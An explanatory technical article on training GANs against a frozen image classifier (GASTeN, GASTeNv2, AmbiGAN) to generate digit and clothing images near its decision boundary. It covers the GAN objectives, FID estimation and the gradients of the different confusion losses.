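# Using conditional GANs to generate images that a trained classifier confuses between two classes

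## Classifiers, decision boundaries and generative adversarial networks

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one produces new pictures resembling a given collection. To study a trained classifier, researchers hold it fixed and train a GAN to make images that look like ordinary members of the collection but receive the wrong label or near-equal scores for two classes. These images show how the classifier behaves on kinds of images that ordinary test sets hardly cover. Most of the work uses small grey pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and some later work uses chest X-rays and photographs.

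### From pixels to a score

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, holds 70,000 grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers at the online retailer Zalando released Fashion-MNIST in 2017 as a harder replacement. It has the same image size and split but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories, such as shirts, coats and sneakers. At 28 pixels a shirt and a coat can be nearly the same grey shape, so some of its classes overlap more than most digits do. A network for either collection trains in minutes on ordinary hardware, which is much of the reason they are popular but also a reason to be cautious about applying results to photographs.

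To a classifier, an MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. The usual design is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image to pick out strokes and corners and then combines what the filters find. It ends with one raw number $a_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

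The classifier labels an image with the class that has the highest score. With two classes, say four and nine, one score is enough, because if $s$ is the score for nine, $1-s$ is the score for four. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class scores higher on the training images.

A classifier's score looks like a probability but may not behave like one. If the classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the inputs that it scores 0.8 for a class belong to that class. Calibration describes scores over many inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the score of any single image is reliable.

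The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes share the top score. For the classifier of fours and nines, it is every image with $s = 0.5$. Since this is one equation in 784 pixel values, the boundary is generally a 783-dimensional surface, and most of the images on it look like television static. The part worth studying lies among images that a person would recognise as digits.

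Test accuracy reveals little about where a classifier's decision boundary runs between the classes. *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions* (Gomes, 2026) uses as its running example a network that separates fours from nines with 98% accuracy. MNIST's test set has roughly 2,000 fours and nines, so 98% means about 40 errors. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each image falls, and most test images probably lie well away from it because people mostly write digits to be legible. Suppose that one test image in a hundred lies close to the boundary and that the network gets half of those wrong. Those errors lower accuracy by only half a percentage point. Two networks with identical accuracy can therefore have quite different boundaries in the region between the classes, where there are few test images.

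### The GAN game

One way to populate that region is to manufacture images for it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the machinery. A generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, and outputs an image $G(z)$. A discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real collection. Both networks act on the same quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's pushes down:

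$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator gives real images values near 1, and the second is large when it gives generated images values near 0. Each round of training updates the discriminator for one or more steps on a batch of real and generated images, then updates the generator for one step.

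Goodfellow and colleagues worked out where this should end. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated images. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting $D^*$ into the value function gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence measures how much the distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal, so the generator does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every input. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Neither assumption holds in practice, and GAN training is unstable.

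A perfect GAN reproduces the proportions of its training data, so if hard-to-read digits are rare in MNIST, they will be just as rare in its output, and generating many of them requires an additional training signal. A second network can provide this signal because the generator never receives real images and learns only from gradients passed back through the discriminator, to which the second network can add its own. GASTeN, a method for generating boundary images, uses the frozen target classifier as this second network.

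In practice almost nobody trains the generator on the minimax formula as it stands, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs treats that version as mostly of theoretical interest. The trouble comes early, when generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence. Let $a$ be the discriminator's raw output before it becomes a probability. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, so for an image with $D = 0.01$ the generator receives a signal of size 0.01, just when it has most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted the non-saturating loss

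$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

whose slope is $-(1-D)$. For the same image the signal has size 0.99. The direction of improvement for a single image stays the same.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced the DCGAN, a design that builds both networks from convolutional layers. Later GANs owe much of their architecture to it, according to Shirvani's survey, *Image Generation Models* (2026). GANs no longer lead the field, and Shirvani credits diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise over many steps, with the later advances in high-quality generation. The difference matters less for grey images of 784 pixels, and a GAN conveniently makes each image in a single pass.

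Mode collapse is a persistent failure in GAN training in which the generator makes nearly the same image whatever its latent vector. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and traced it to updating the generator too much without updating the discriminator. It is a particular hazard here because a generator that always produced the same image, with a score of exactly 0.5, would satisfy any objective that depends only on the classifier's score, but would reveal only one point of the decision boundary.

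### Giving the networks a label

An ordinary GAN trained on MNIST offers no control over which digit comes out. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fixed this by feeding extra information $y$, such as a class label, to both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x \mid y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid y)))]$$

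The discriminator receives $y$ in the second term too, although Mirza and Osindero's notation leaves it out. It can therefore detect a flawless seven labelled "three" as a fake, so the generator has to make its image match the label. Their MNIST generator combined 100 random numbers with the label and produced recognisable digits of each class on request. It scored worse than the unconditional GAN on the likelihood estimate used at the time (132 against 225, where higher is better), and they presented it as a proof of concept.

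In *Conditional GAN*, a worked example for the Keras software library, Paul (2021) writes the label as ten numbers, nine zeros and a single one, and appends them to a latent vector of 128, which gives the generator 138 inputs. For the discriminator, he stacks the same ten numbers onto the image as ten extra layers, each of one constant value. He then holds the latent vector fixed and moves the label from "two" to "six" in nine steps, so that the middle image has a label that is half of each. That image may well look like something in between, but no classifier was used to make it, and a label halfway between two classes need not produce an image that a given classifier scores near 0.5.

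A classifier does take part in the auxiliary-classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, of Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*. Its discriminator does not receive the label. It has to predict the label, along with the source of the image, so the objective has two parts. The part for the source, $L_S$, is the value function of the ordinary GAN. The part for the class, $L_C$, measures how well the discriminator recognises the right class. If $q_c(x)$ is the score that it gives class $c$ on image $x$, then

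$$L_C = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}[\log q_c(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,c}[\log q_c(G(z,c))]$$

where the first term averages over real images with their labels and the second over generated images with the labels that the generator received.

The AC-GAN's discriminator is trained to maximise $L_S + L_C$ and its generator to maximise $L_C - L_S$. Because both maximise $L_C$, training favours images whose class is easy to recognise, which is the opposite of what generating boundary images requires. The AC-GAN's classifier also changes throughout training, whereas a target classifier must stay fixed. The idea of using a classifier's output as part of the generator's loss still applies.

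Odena and colleagues also devised a check for collapse, which measures the similarity of 100 random pairs of images within each class on a scale from 0 to 1. For 847 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the generated images were more varied than the real photographs in the least varied class. This threshold is lenient, and generated images were more similar to each other on average (0.18) than real ones (0.05). The check is still useful because a generator that had memorised one good example per class would get a perfect score if it were judged only by how many of its images were correctly recognised.

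### Measuring realism with FID

Diversity within a class says nothing about whether the images look real. For that, the field mostly relies on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. The computation passes every image through Inception-v3, a classifier of photographs, and keeps the 2,048 numbers of its last pooling layer as a description of the image's content. It then takes the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of those descriptions over the generated set, and likewise $m_w$ and $C_w$ over the real set:

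$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

This is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. The mean term grows when the generated images differ from the real ones on average, and the trace term grows when their variety differs. If a generator collapses to a single image, its covariance $C$ is zero and the trace term equals the total variance of the real set, so FID penalises collapse as well as poor image quality. Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and found that FID rose steadily with the damage.

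FID measures the quality of a set of images, not of any single image. It is also unreliable on small sets, where the estimate tends to be too high. A perfect generator, for example, has a true FID of zero, but the mean and covariance of any finite sample are slightly wrong, and because FID cannot be negative, these errors can only raise the estimate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian features the worst-case bias of the usual estimate is of order $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of generated images. For 2,048 features, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million, far more than the usual 50,000 images. They cite an example from *Demystifying MMD GANs* by Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order.

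Using the same number of images for every generator does not fix this, because the size of the bias depends on the generator. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) trained two DCGANs of identical architecture and found that their FID ranking reversed as the sample size changed. Because the bias is almost exactly proportional to $1/n$, they compute FID at several sample sizes, fit a straight line against $1/n$, and take the line's value at $1/n = 0$. Chen and colleagues have since developed better estimators, but most FIDs published before then use the plain formula.

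FID is harder to interpret for digits. A pair such as four and nine has only about 12,000 real training images, while the theory of Chen and colleagues treats the real distribution as known exactly. Inception-v3 learned its features from colour photographs, and a 28-pixel image must be enlarged roughly tenfold in each direction to fit its input. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports Parmar and colleagues' finding that image-resizing functions in common software libraries introduce artefacts, and that the choice of function alone can change FID drastically. A difference of a few FID points between two sets of generated digits is therefore weak evidence unless the same code computed both scores from large samples.

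### Four digits that are hard for different reasons

A realistic generated image with a score of 0.5 can have several explanations, because at least four different things can make a digit hard for a classifier. Below, $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that image $x$ is a nine, and $s(x)$ is the score that the classifier gives it. Gomes's talk illustrates each case with one digit and one score. These scores are examples, not measurements.

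A digit whose upper loop stops just short of closing is truly ambiguous. Some people who draw it mean a four and others mean a nine, and the pixels don't determine which. For such a digit, $\eta(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, whatever any model outputs. Gomes gives her example a score of 0.51, which is the right answer for an evenly split digit. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. It belongs to the task itself, so more training data or a better network will not remove it.

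A classifier can also be uncertain about an image that is clear to people. Every reader sees a nine with an unusually curled tail as a nine, so $\eta(x)$ is practically 1, but this network scores it 0.48 because the training set contained few like it. The ambiguity is specific to the model, since a second network with the same accuracy might score the same image 0.99. Such uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has failed to learn, and adding curly nines to the training set should remove it.

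A four in black ink on a white background is out of distribution for a network trained on MNIST, where every digit is white on black. People can read it easily, but the training set contained nothing similar to constrain the network's score, so the score could take any value. In Gomes's example, an image unlike any training sample gets a score of 0.16, which looks fairly confident. This is also epistemic uncertainty, but it can't be seen from the score. Other out-of-distribution inputs, such as a letter or a shoe, have no correct digit label.

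An adversarial example usually starts as an ordinary image, such as a legible nine. An attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice until the network's label flips, usually using the network's gradients to find the changes that move the score most. The true label stays as certain as before, so the error involves no aleatoric uncertainty. It is epistemic in the broad sense that the fault lies in the network, though the network may still give a high score, as it does for Gomes's perturbed digit (0.82). Unrestricted adversarial examples are misclassified inputs made from scratch rather than by altering an existing image. A generator trained against a classifier can produce them.

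The four are not always clearly distinct. Gomes includes a blurred digit, with a score of 0.53. Light blur leaves the digit legible and confuses only the model, while heavy blur removes the strokes that distinguish a four from a nine and makes the image itself ambiguous.

All four can produce a score of exactly 0.5. In the adversarial case, if tiny changes lower the score of a clear nine from 0.98 to 0.18, then by continuity the score passes through 0.5 on the way, and the image at that point still looks like a plain nine. The classifier reduces 784 numbers to one, and we can't recover $\eta(x)$ from that score, or how common images like $x$ are in the data.

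A score of 0.5 does not show that an image is ambiguous, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. If a classifier gives 100 images a score of 0.5 between four and nine, it is perfectly calibrated on them when 50 are clear fours and 50 are clear nines, although none of the images is ambiguous. It is also perfectly calibrated when each image is equally likely to be a four or a nine, in which case all of them are ambiguous.

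Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the target classifier. A discriminator provides some of it because its output reflects how typical an image is of the real data, which tends to rule out images of shoes or static. But that output does not indicate whether a realistic digit with a score of 0.5 would also confuse a human reader or only this network. To find out, researchers need other classifiers or human judges, and some have built sets of truly ambiguous digits for comparison.

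## Training a generator against a frozen classifier

In *GASTeN*, Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023) introduced generative adversarial stress test networks and tried them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The method adds to the generator's loss a term that shrinks as a frozen two-class classifier's score nears 0.5. Later work from Porto and Leiden keeps the training loop and changes the added term, the architecture or the classifier.

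The generator and discriminator follow the DCGAN design. The generator receives a latent vector but no label, so this is not a conditional GAN in Mirza and Osindero's sense. The generator trains on a mixture of two classes, such as fours and nines, and would produce both at random without the added loss term. That term uses the classifier's score to guide the generator's output, as a label does in a conditional GAN.

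### One image through the loop

The loop is easiest to follow with a single image, in the order that de Jong (2024), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Model Performance*, gives for it. Suppose that the generator already makes legible fours and nines, and write $C(x)$ for the target classifier's score for nine. The generator turns a latent vector $z$ into an image $G(z)$. That image goes to the discriminator, which by now has had its own update on real and generated images, and separately to the target classifier. Say that the discriminator outputs 0.3 and the classifier 0.9, so the image looks somewhat artificial and scores as a fairly clear nine. The generator's loss combines the two outputs:

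$$L_G = -\log D(G(z)) + \alpha\,\lvert C(G(z)) - 0.5\rvert$$

The weight $\alpha$ scales the classifier term in the loss. With a typical value of $\alpha = 25$, the loss for this image is $1.2 + 25 \times 0.4 = 11.2$.

The training software then works backwards from the loss to find how each pixel affects it. Let $u$ be the discriminator's raw output and $a$ the classifier's, each before the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the image $x$ is

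$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial x} = -(1-D)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(C-0.5)\;C(1-C)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

In the example, the two coefficients are $-0.7$ and $25 \times 0.09 = 2.25$. Gradient descent on this loss therefore favors pixel changes that raise $u$ and lower $a$, making the image look more real and less like a nine, perhaps by opening the top of its loop. The chain rule then converts these pixel changes into changes to the generator's weights, which are the only weights updated in this step. Because the generator uses the same weights for every latent vector, the update also alters all the other images it can make.

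The classifier's weights enter the calculation through $\partial a/\partial x$, but the optimiser never changes them. If it did, the finished images would lie near the boundary of a different classifier from the one under study. Gradients must still pass through the frozen classifier, because switching them off would cut the path from the score back to the pixels and leave the added term with no effect. Layers that behave randomly in training, such as dropout, must also run in prediction mode, or the same image would get a different score at each step.

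The loop needs $\partial a/\partial x$, so it works only for someone who has the classifier's weights. A service that returns only scores does not provide this gradient. The generator does not have to be a GAN. In her 2026 talk, Gomes presented a successor that replaces the GAN with Stable Diffusion, an image diffusion model, and uses classifier guidance, in which a classifier's gradient steers the image as it forms.

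The discriminator keeps learning throughout training, and it works against the classifier term even when the boundary images are flawless. If 1% of real digits and half of the generated ones fall in some region near the boundary, Goodfellow and colleagues' formula gives the best discriminator's output there as about $0.01/(0.01+0.5)$, or 0.02. Images in that region are fifty times more common among the generated digits than among the real ones, so the GAN loss moves the generator away from them. The weight $\alpha$ must be large enough relative to the GAN loss to overcome this. Its relative size matters because Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each network parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so doubling the whole loss changes little.

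### Why the classifier term comes late

At the start of training, a generator outputs static. If the classifier term were included from the first step, the generator could reduce it to zero with static that happens to score 0.5. GASTeN therefore trains in two stages and adds the classifier term only in the second.

*Ordinary GAN training*

1. Train the target classifier on the two classes and freeze its weights. Give the generator and discriminator random weights.
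2. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of latent vectors. Update the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones.
3. Update the generator with the loss $-\log D(G(z))$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of epochs, an epoch being one pass through the real images.

*Training with the classifier term*

5. Draw new latent vectors, generate images from them, and update the discriminator as in step 2.
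6. Pass the generated images through the frozen classifier and compute the classifier term from the scores.
7. Add $\alpha$ times this term to $-\log D(G(z))$, average over the batch, and update the generator alone.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7, recording FID and the average distance of the scores from 0.5, and use both to decide when to stop.

De Jong's runs had ten epochs of ordinary training, then forty with the classifier term. On eights and zeros, three runs with the original settings had nearly converged on the same FID after six epochs. Their FIDs diverged again when the classifier term was added, took about ten more epochs to settle, and then stopped improving. One would expect this after changing the objective of a GAN that had reached a rough balance.

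Other papers use quite different schedules. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira et al., 2024) uses five epochs of ordinary training and ten with the classifier term for MNIST, and ten and fifteen for Fashion-MNIST. The length of the second stage was chosen to keep both FID and the distance from 0.5 low. *GASTeNv2* (Teixeira, Gomes et al., 2024) pre-trains for five or ten epochs because those values gave less mode collapse and better FID in the original experiments. *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs* (Teixeira, Gomes et al., 2025) has the longest schedule, with 100 epochs of ordinary training followed by 50 with the classifier term. AmbiGAN replaces the single target classifier with the average of 50 frozen ones, but the training loop is otherwise the same.

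Pre-training gives the generator a good starting point, but in the second stage the generator can still lower the classifier term by adding noise to its digits. De Jong found noisy images of this kind. Only the discriminator discourages them during this stage.

### Confusion distance and its average

For a two-class score $s$, the confusion distance is $\lvert s - 0.5\rvert$, which ranges from 0 on the decision boundary to 0.5 for a score of 0 or 1. The average confusion distance (ACD) is its mean over a set of generated images. Clear digits have an ACD close to 0.5 under an accurate and confident classifier, and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an ACD of 0.25.

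The classifier term in the original GASTeN loss is the confusion distance multiplied by $\alpha$, so its average over a batch is $\alpha$ times the batch's ACD. Because the generator trains directly on the metric that researchers later report, a low ACD mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

Because ACD is an average, it also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. ACD is 0.1 if 100 images all score 0.6, and also if 80 score exactly 0.5 and the other 20 score 1. For this reason, researchers usually generate many images and keep those near the boundary. Gomes and colleagues generated 15,000 for each classifier and kept those with "ACD < 0.1", which in practice means that each image's own confusion distance was below 0.1, or that it scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

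### The Gaussian loss is a weighted squared error

GASTeNv2 made two changes. Cunha and colleagues had put linear layers at the start of the generator and the end of the discriminator, and Teixeira and colleagues restored DCGAN's convolutional layers there. They also replaced the confusion distance with a Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

$$L_{\text{GNLL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(C(G(z)) - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

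This formula usually serves networks that predict a quantity together with its uncertainty. Such a network outputs a variance $\sigma^2$ for each input. A large variance makes the second term small whatever the error, and the logarithm is there to make large variances costly. In GASTeNv2 the researcher picks $\sigma^2$ before training and it never changes. The logarithm is then a constant, with a slope of zero. For $\sigma^2 = 0.005$ it equals about $-2.65$, which lowers the reported loss but has no influence on the generator. What remains is

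$$\alpha\,L_{\text{GNLL}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}\,(C(G(z)) - 0.5)^2 + \text{constant}$$

This is a squared error with weight $\alpha/2\sigma^2$. Only the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\sigma^2$ affects the loss, so they are effectively one setting. Teixeira and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 1, each with $\sigma^2$ at 0.01 and 0.005, which gives weights from 25 to 100. Two of the six combinations are the same loss, because $\alpha = 1$ with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ with $\sigma^2 = 0.005$ both give a weight of 50. Any difference between these two combinations' results comes from chance in training.

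The AmbiGAN experiments used much weaker settings. Teixeira and colleagues chose them by prioritizing FID as long as ACD stayed acceptable, and the best runs all had $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The corresponding weights are 2.5 for digits and 7.5 for clothing and chest X-rays, compared with 100 for the GASTeNv2 runs with the lowest ACD. This difference isn't visible from $\alpha$ alone, which is 0.5, 1.5 and 1, respectively.

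Anyone implementing the loss should take the formula from the AmbiGAN paper. GASTeNv2 prints it without the bracket that should follow $\alpha$:

$$L_G^{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\sigma^2) + \frac{(C(G(z))-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

As written, $\alpha$ multiplies only the constant, so changing it would not affect the generator. The preceding line of the derivation, $L_G^{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\cdot L_{\text{GNLL}}$, shows that $\alpha$ is meant to multiply the whole of $L_{\text{GNLL}}$, and the AmbiGAN version includes the missing bracket. The omission matters less for GASTeNv2's headline settings because they all use $\alpha = 1$, where the two readings agree.

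A more substantial problem concerns what $\sigma^2$ means. Teixeira and colleagues describe the loss as targeting a distribution of scores centred on 0.5 with variance $\sigma^2$. They say that a variance of 0.01 implies 68.2% of scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and that with 0.005, 95.4% fall between 0.36 and 0.64. (The first range covers one standard deviation on each side and the second covers two. Like for like, the one-deviation ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.43 to 0.57.) But the loss contains no such target. Averaged over many images, the squared error splits into two parts:

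$$\mathbb{E}[(C-0.5)^2] = (\bar{C}-0.5)^2 + \text{Var}(C)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the mean score. The loss therefore always favours a smaller variance, whatever the value of $\sigma^2$, and is lowest when every image scores exactly 0.5. If the finished scores do have a spread near $\sigma$, this comes from the balance with the GAN loss.

The Gaussian loss and the confusion distance both depend only on the classifier's score, so neither penalises a generator that collapses to one boundary image. None of the runs with the restored DCGAN layers collapsed under either loss. The architecture is therefore a likelier explanation for the absence of mode collapse than the variance setting, which Teixeira and colleagues suggest helps to avoid it.

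### How hard each loss pushes on the score

Although $\sigma^2$ sets no target, the squared error does behave differently from the confusion distance. The difference shows in the slopes with respect to the score. For the confusion distance, the slope has size $\alpha$ everywhere except at the boundary itself, where it changes sign. For the Gaussian loss, it has size

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\,\lvert C-0.5\rvert$$

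and so grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. With $\alpha = 25$, the confusion distance gives a slope of 25 at a score of 0.9, at 0.6 and at 0.51. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.005$, the Gaussian loss gives 80 at 0.9, 20 at 0.6 and 2 at 0.51. The two are equal where $200\,\lvert C-0.5\rvert = 25$, which is 0.125 from the boundary, at scores of 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range the Gaussian loss pushes harder, although its $\alpha$ is 25 times smaller.

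Weights of 1 for one loss and 25 for the other therefore don't show which is stronger. Teixeira and colleagues chose their values of $\alpha$ after judging that the Gaussian and GAN losses were similar in size. But training depends on the slopes of the losses, and the constant in the Gaussian loss changes its size without changing its slope. The Gaussian loss is $-2.65$ at a score of 0.5 and about 13.4 at 0.9.

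Suppose, as a simplification, that the GAN loss pushes an image's score away from 0.5 with a constant slope of 10. The confusion distance pushes it back with a slope of 25 at every score, so the image ends up on the boundary. The Gaussian loss pushes back with a slope of $200\,\lvert C-0.5\rvert$, which equals 10 at a score of 0.55 or 0.45, so the image settles there. If the GAN loss has a slope of 30 instead, it outweighs the confusion distance at every score, and the image's score drifts towards 0 or 1. Under the Gaussian loss, the score still settles, at 0.65 or 0.35.

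In this picture, the confusion distance produces all-or-nothing results, while the Gaussian loss produces compromises. The difference will be less sharp in practice, because a real GAN loss does not push with constant force and changing one image affects the others. The picture still shows how $\sigma^2$ works as a tolerance. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 halves the weight and moves the image that settled at 0.55 to 0.6. Halving $\alpha$ would do the same.

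The slope of the confusion distance also jumps from $-25$ to $25$ at the boundary, a score of 0.5. The loss therefore pushes an image with a score of 0.49 upwards at full strength, and if the score lands at 0.52, pushes it back equally hard. The gradient of the squared error shrinks to zero at 0.5, which lets the GAN loss improve the image's appearance once its score is close enough.

### Divergence from a uniform distribution

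*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee et al., 2017) used a third classifier term some years before GASTeN, for a different problem. The goal was to generate images just outside the training data, on which a classifier could learn to be uncertain. The term penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class the same probability, and the classifier's scores $P$. This divergence is zero when the scores are equal and grows as they become more uneven. Lee and colleagues first treated the classifier as fixed, then trained it alongside the GAN.

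In the generator's loss, the KL term is meant to move images to where the real data are sparse, and the GAN loss is meant to keep them from straying too far. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) describes the weight $\beta$ on the KL term as controlling how close the images lie to the edge of the real data. This assumes that the classifier is less confident where data are sparse. A classifier that has learned to be uncertain there may meet this condition, but an ordinary frozen one might not. With a frozen classifier, the KL term therefore moves images toward the decision boundary, which may not be at the edge of the data.

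*Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (2019) starts from an AC-GAN and adds the KL penalty, computed on a separate classifier with fixed weights. Its generator receives a label. *HAD-GAN* (2019), a defence against adversarial examples, adopts the same penalty, also with the original classifier's parameters fixed.

For two classes the divergence reduces to a function of one score $s$:

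$$\text{KL}(U\,\|\,P) = \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{s} + \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1-s} = -\tfrac12\log\big(4s(1-s)\big)$$

Close to the boundary this is approximately $2(s-0.5)^2$, so it is another squared error. With $\beta = 50$ it matches the Gaussian loss of weight 100. Far from the boundary the two part company, because the KL divergence has no upper limit. Its slope with respect to the score is

$$\beta\,\frac{s-0.5}{s(1-s)}$$

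which for $\beta = 50$ is 21 at a score of 0.6 and 222 at 0.9, against 20 and 80 for the Gaussian loss.

The order of $U$ and $P$ matters. The reversed divergence, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$, equals $\log 2$ minus the entropy of the scores, so it cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) maximises this term to train a generator to produce unusual images that the classifier scores confidently. Maximising a bounded function is safer than maximising an unbounded one. For a generator trained to produce images near the decision boundary, which is the opposite aim, the divergence with $U$ first is preferable, for a reason that becomes clear once the sigmoid is included in the calculation.

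### When the score is close to 0 or 1

The generator cannot change the score directly. It changes pixels, the pixels change the raw output $a$, and the sigmoid turns $a$ into the score. The slope of the sigmoid is

$$\frac{dC}{da} = C(1-C)$$

This factor is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 at a score of 0.9 and about 0.001 at 0.999. Every classifier term's slope is multiplied by it before reaching the generator. The table gives the magnitude of the resulting slope with respect to $a$ for the three losses, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.005$ for the Gaussian loss.

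| Score | $C(1-C)$ | Confusion distance, $\alpha = 25$ | Gaussian loss | KL divergence, $\beta = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.79 | 0.17 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 24.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 25 |

The confusion distance acts most strongly on images that are already near the boundary and hardly at all on clear digits. The signal from the Gaussian loss peaks at a score of about 0.79. For very confident scores it is about four times as strong as the signal from the confusion distance, but both fade because the sigmoid flattens. In the KL divergence, the factor $s(1-s)$ in the denominator cancels the sigmoid's slope exactly, leaving $\beta(s-0.5)$, so the signal is strongest where the classifier is most confident. The reversed divergence has no such cancellation, and its slope at a score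 of 0.999 and the same weight is about 0.35.

After ordinary GAN training, the generator makes mostly typical digits, and an accurate classifier gives most of those a score very near 0 or 1. The sigmoid is almost flat at those scores, so under the confusion distance these images provide almost no gradient when the second stage begins. The gradient towards the boundary comes mainly from the few images the classifier is less certain about. In GASTeNv2's experiments on threes and fives with the original architecture, the lowest ACD reached was higher for classifiers with more filters, which were also more accurate. The sigmoid may explain part of that, but a more accurate classifier may also leave fewer realistic images for the generator to find near its boundary.

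Two classifiers with the same decision boundary can give GASTeN's generator very different training signals, because greater confidence can weaken the signal. If all of a classifier's raw outputs are multiplied by three, every label stays the same, and an image that scored 0.5 still does. But a score of 0.9 becomes 0.9986, and the slope of the score with respect to the original raw output falls from 0.09 to 0.004. When a raw output is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1, and the slope becomes exactly zero. So if a generator fails to reach the boundary of an overconfident classifier, the scale of the classifier's raw outputs may be the cause.

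A simple remedy is to divide the raw outputs by a constant before the sigmoid, which softens the scores without moving the decision boundary. Another is to use the KL term, provided that the software computes it from the raw outputs rather than the rounded scores. The KL term's stronger signal has a drawback, because it pushes hardest on the clear, typical digits that the discriminator favours. Teixeira and colleagues compared only the confusion distance with the Gaussian loss, so their experiments don't show whether the stronger signal outweighs this drawback.

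The sigmoid causes more trouble when the target score is close to 0 or 1. Teixeira and colleagues point out that the centre of the Gaussian loss need not be 0.5, and that setting it to 1 would produce images that the classifier assigns to the positive class with complete confidence. With $\sigma^2 = 0.005$, the slope with respect to $a$ then has size $200\,C(1-C)^2$. This is 1.8 at a score of 0.9 but only 0.02 at 0.99, so progress nearly stops well before the target. The ordinary classification loss, $-\log C$, has a slope of size $1-C$, which also shrinks near the target but is close to 1 for images that start far on the wrong side of the boundary. For those images, the slope of the squared error shrinks as the score approaches 0, and is only 0.2 at a score of 0.001.

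## Choosing which two classes are confused

A two-class classifier has a single decision boundary, so the losses described so far don't need a term specifying which classes to confuse. A classifier for all ten digits can have a boundary for each of the 45 pairs of classes, and a generator trained only to confuse it may end up producing images for whichever pair is easiest.

GASTeN, GASTeNv2 and AmbiGAN avoid this problem by training the classifier and the GAN on only two classes. None is label-conditional, although Teixeira and colleagues title their description of GASTeNv2 "Gaussian Conditional GASTeN". Teixeira and colleagues leave classifiers with more classes to future work, and AmbiGAN, a year later, is still limited to two.

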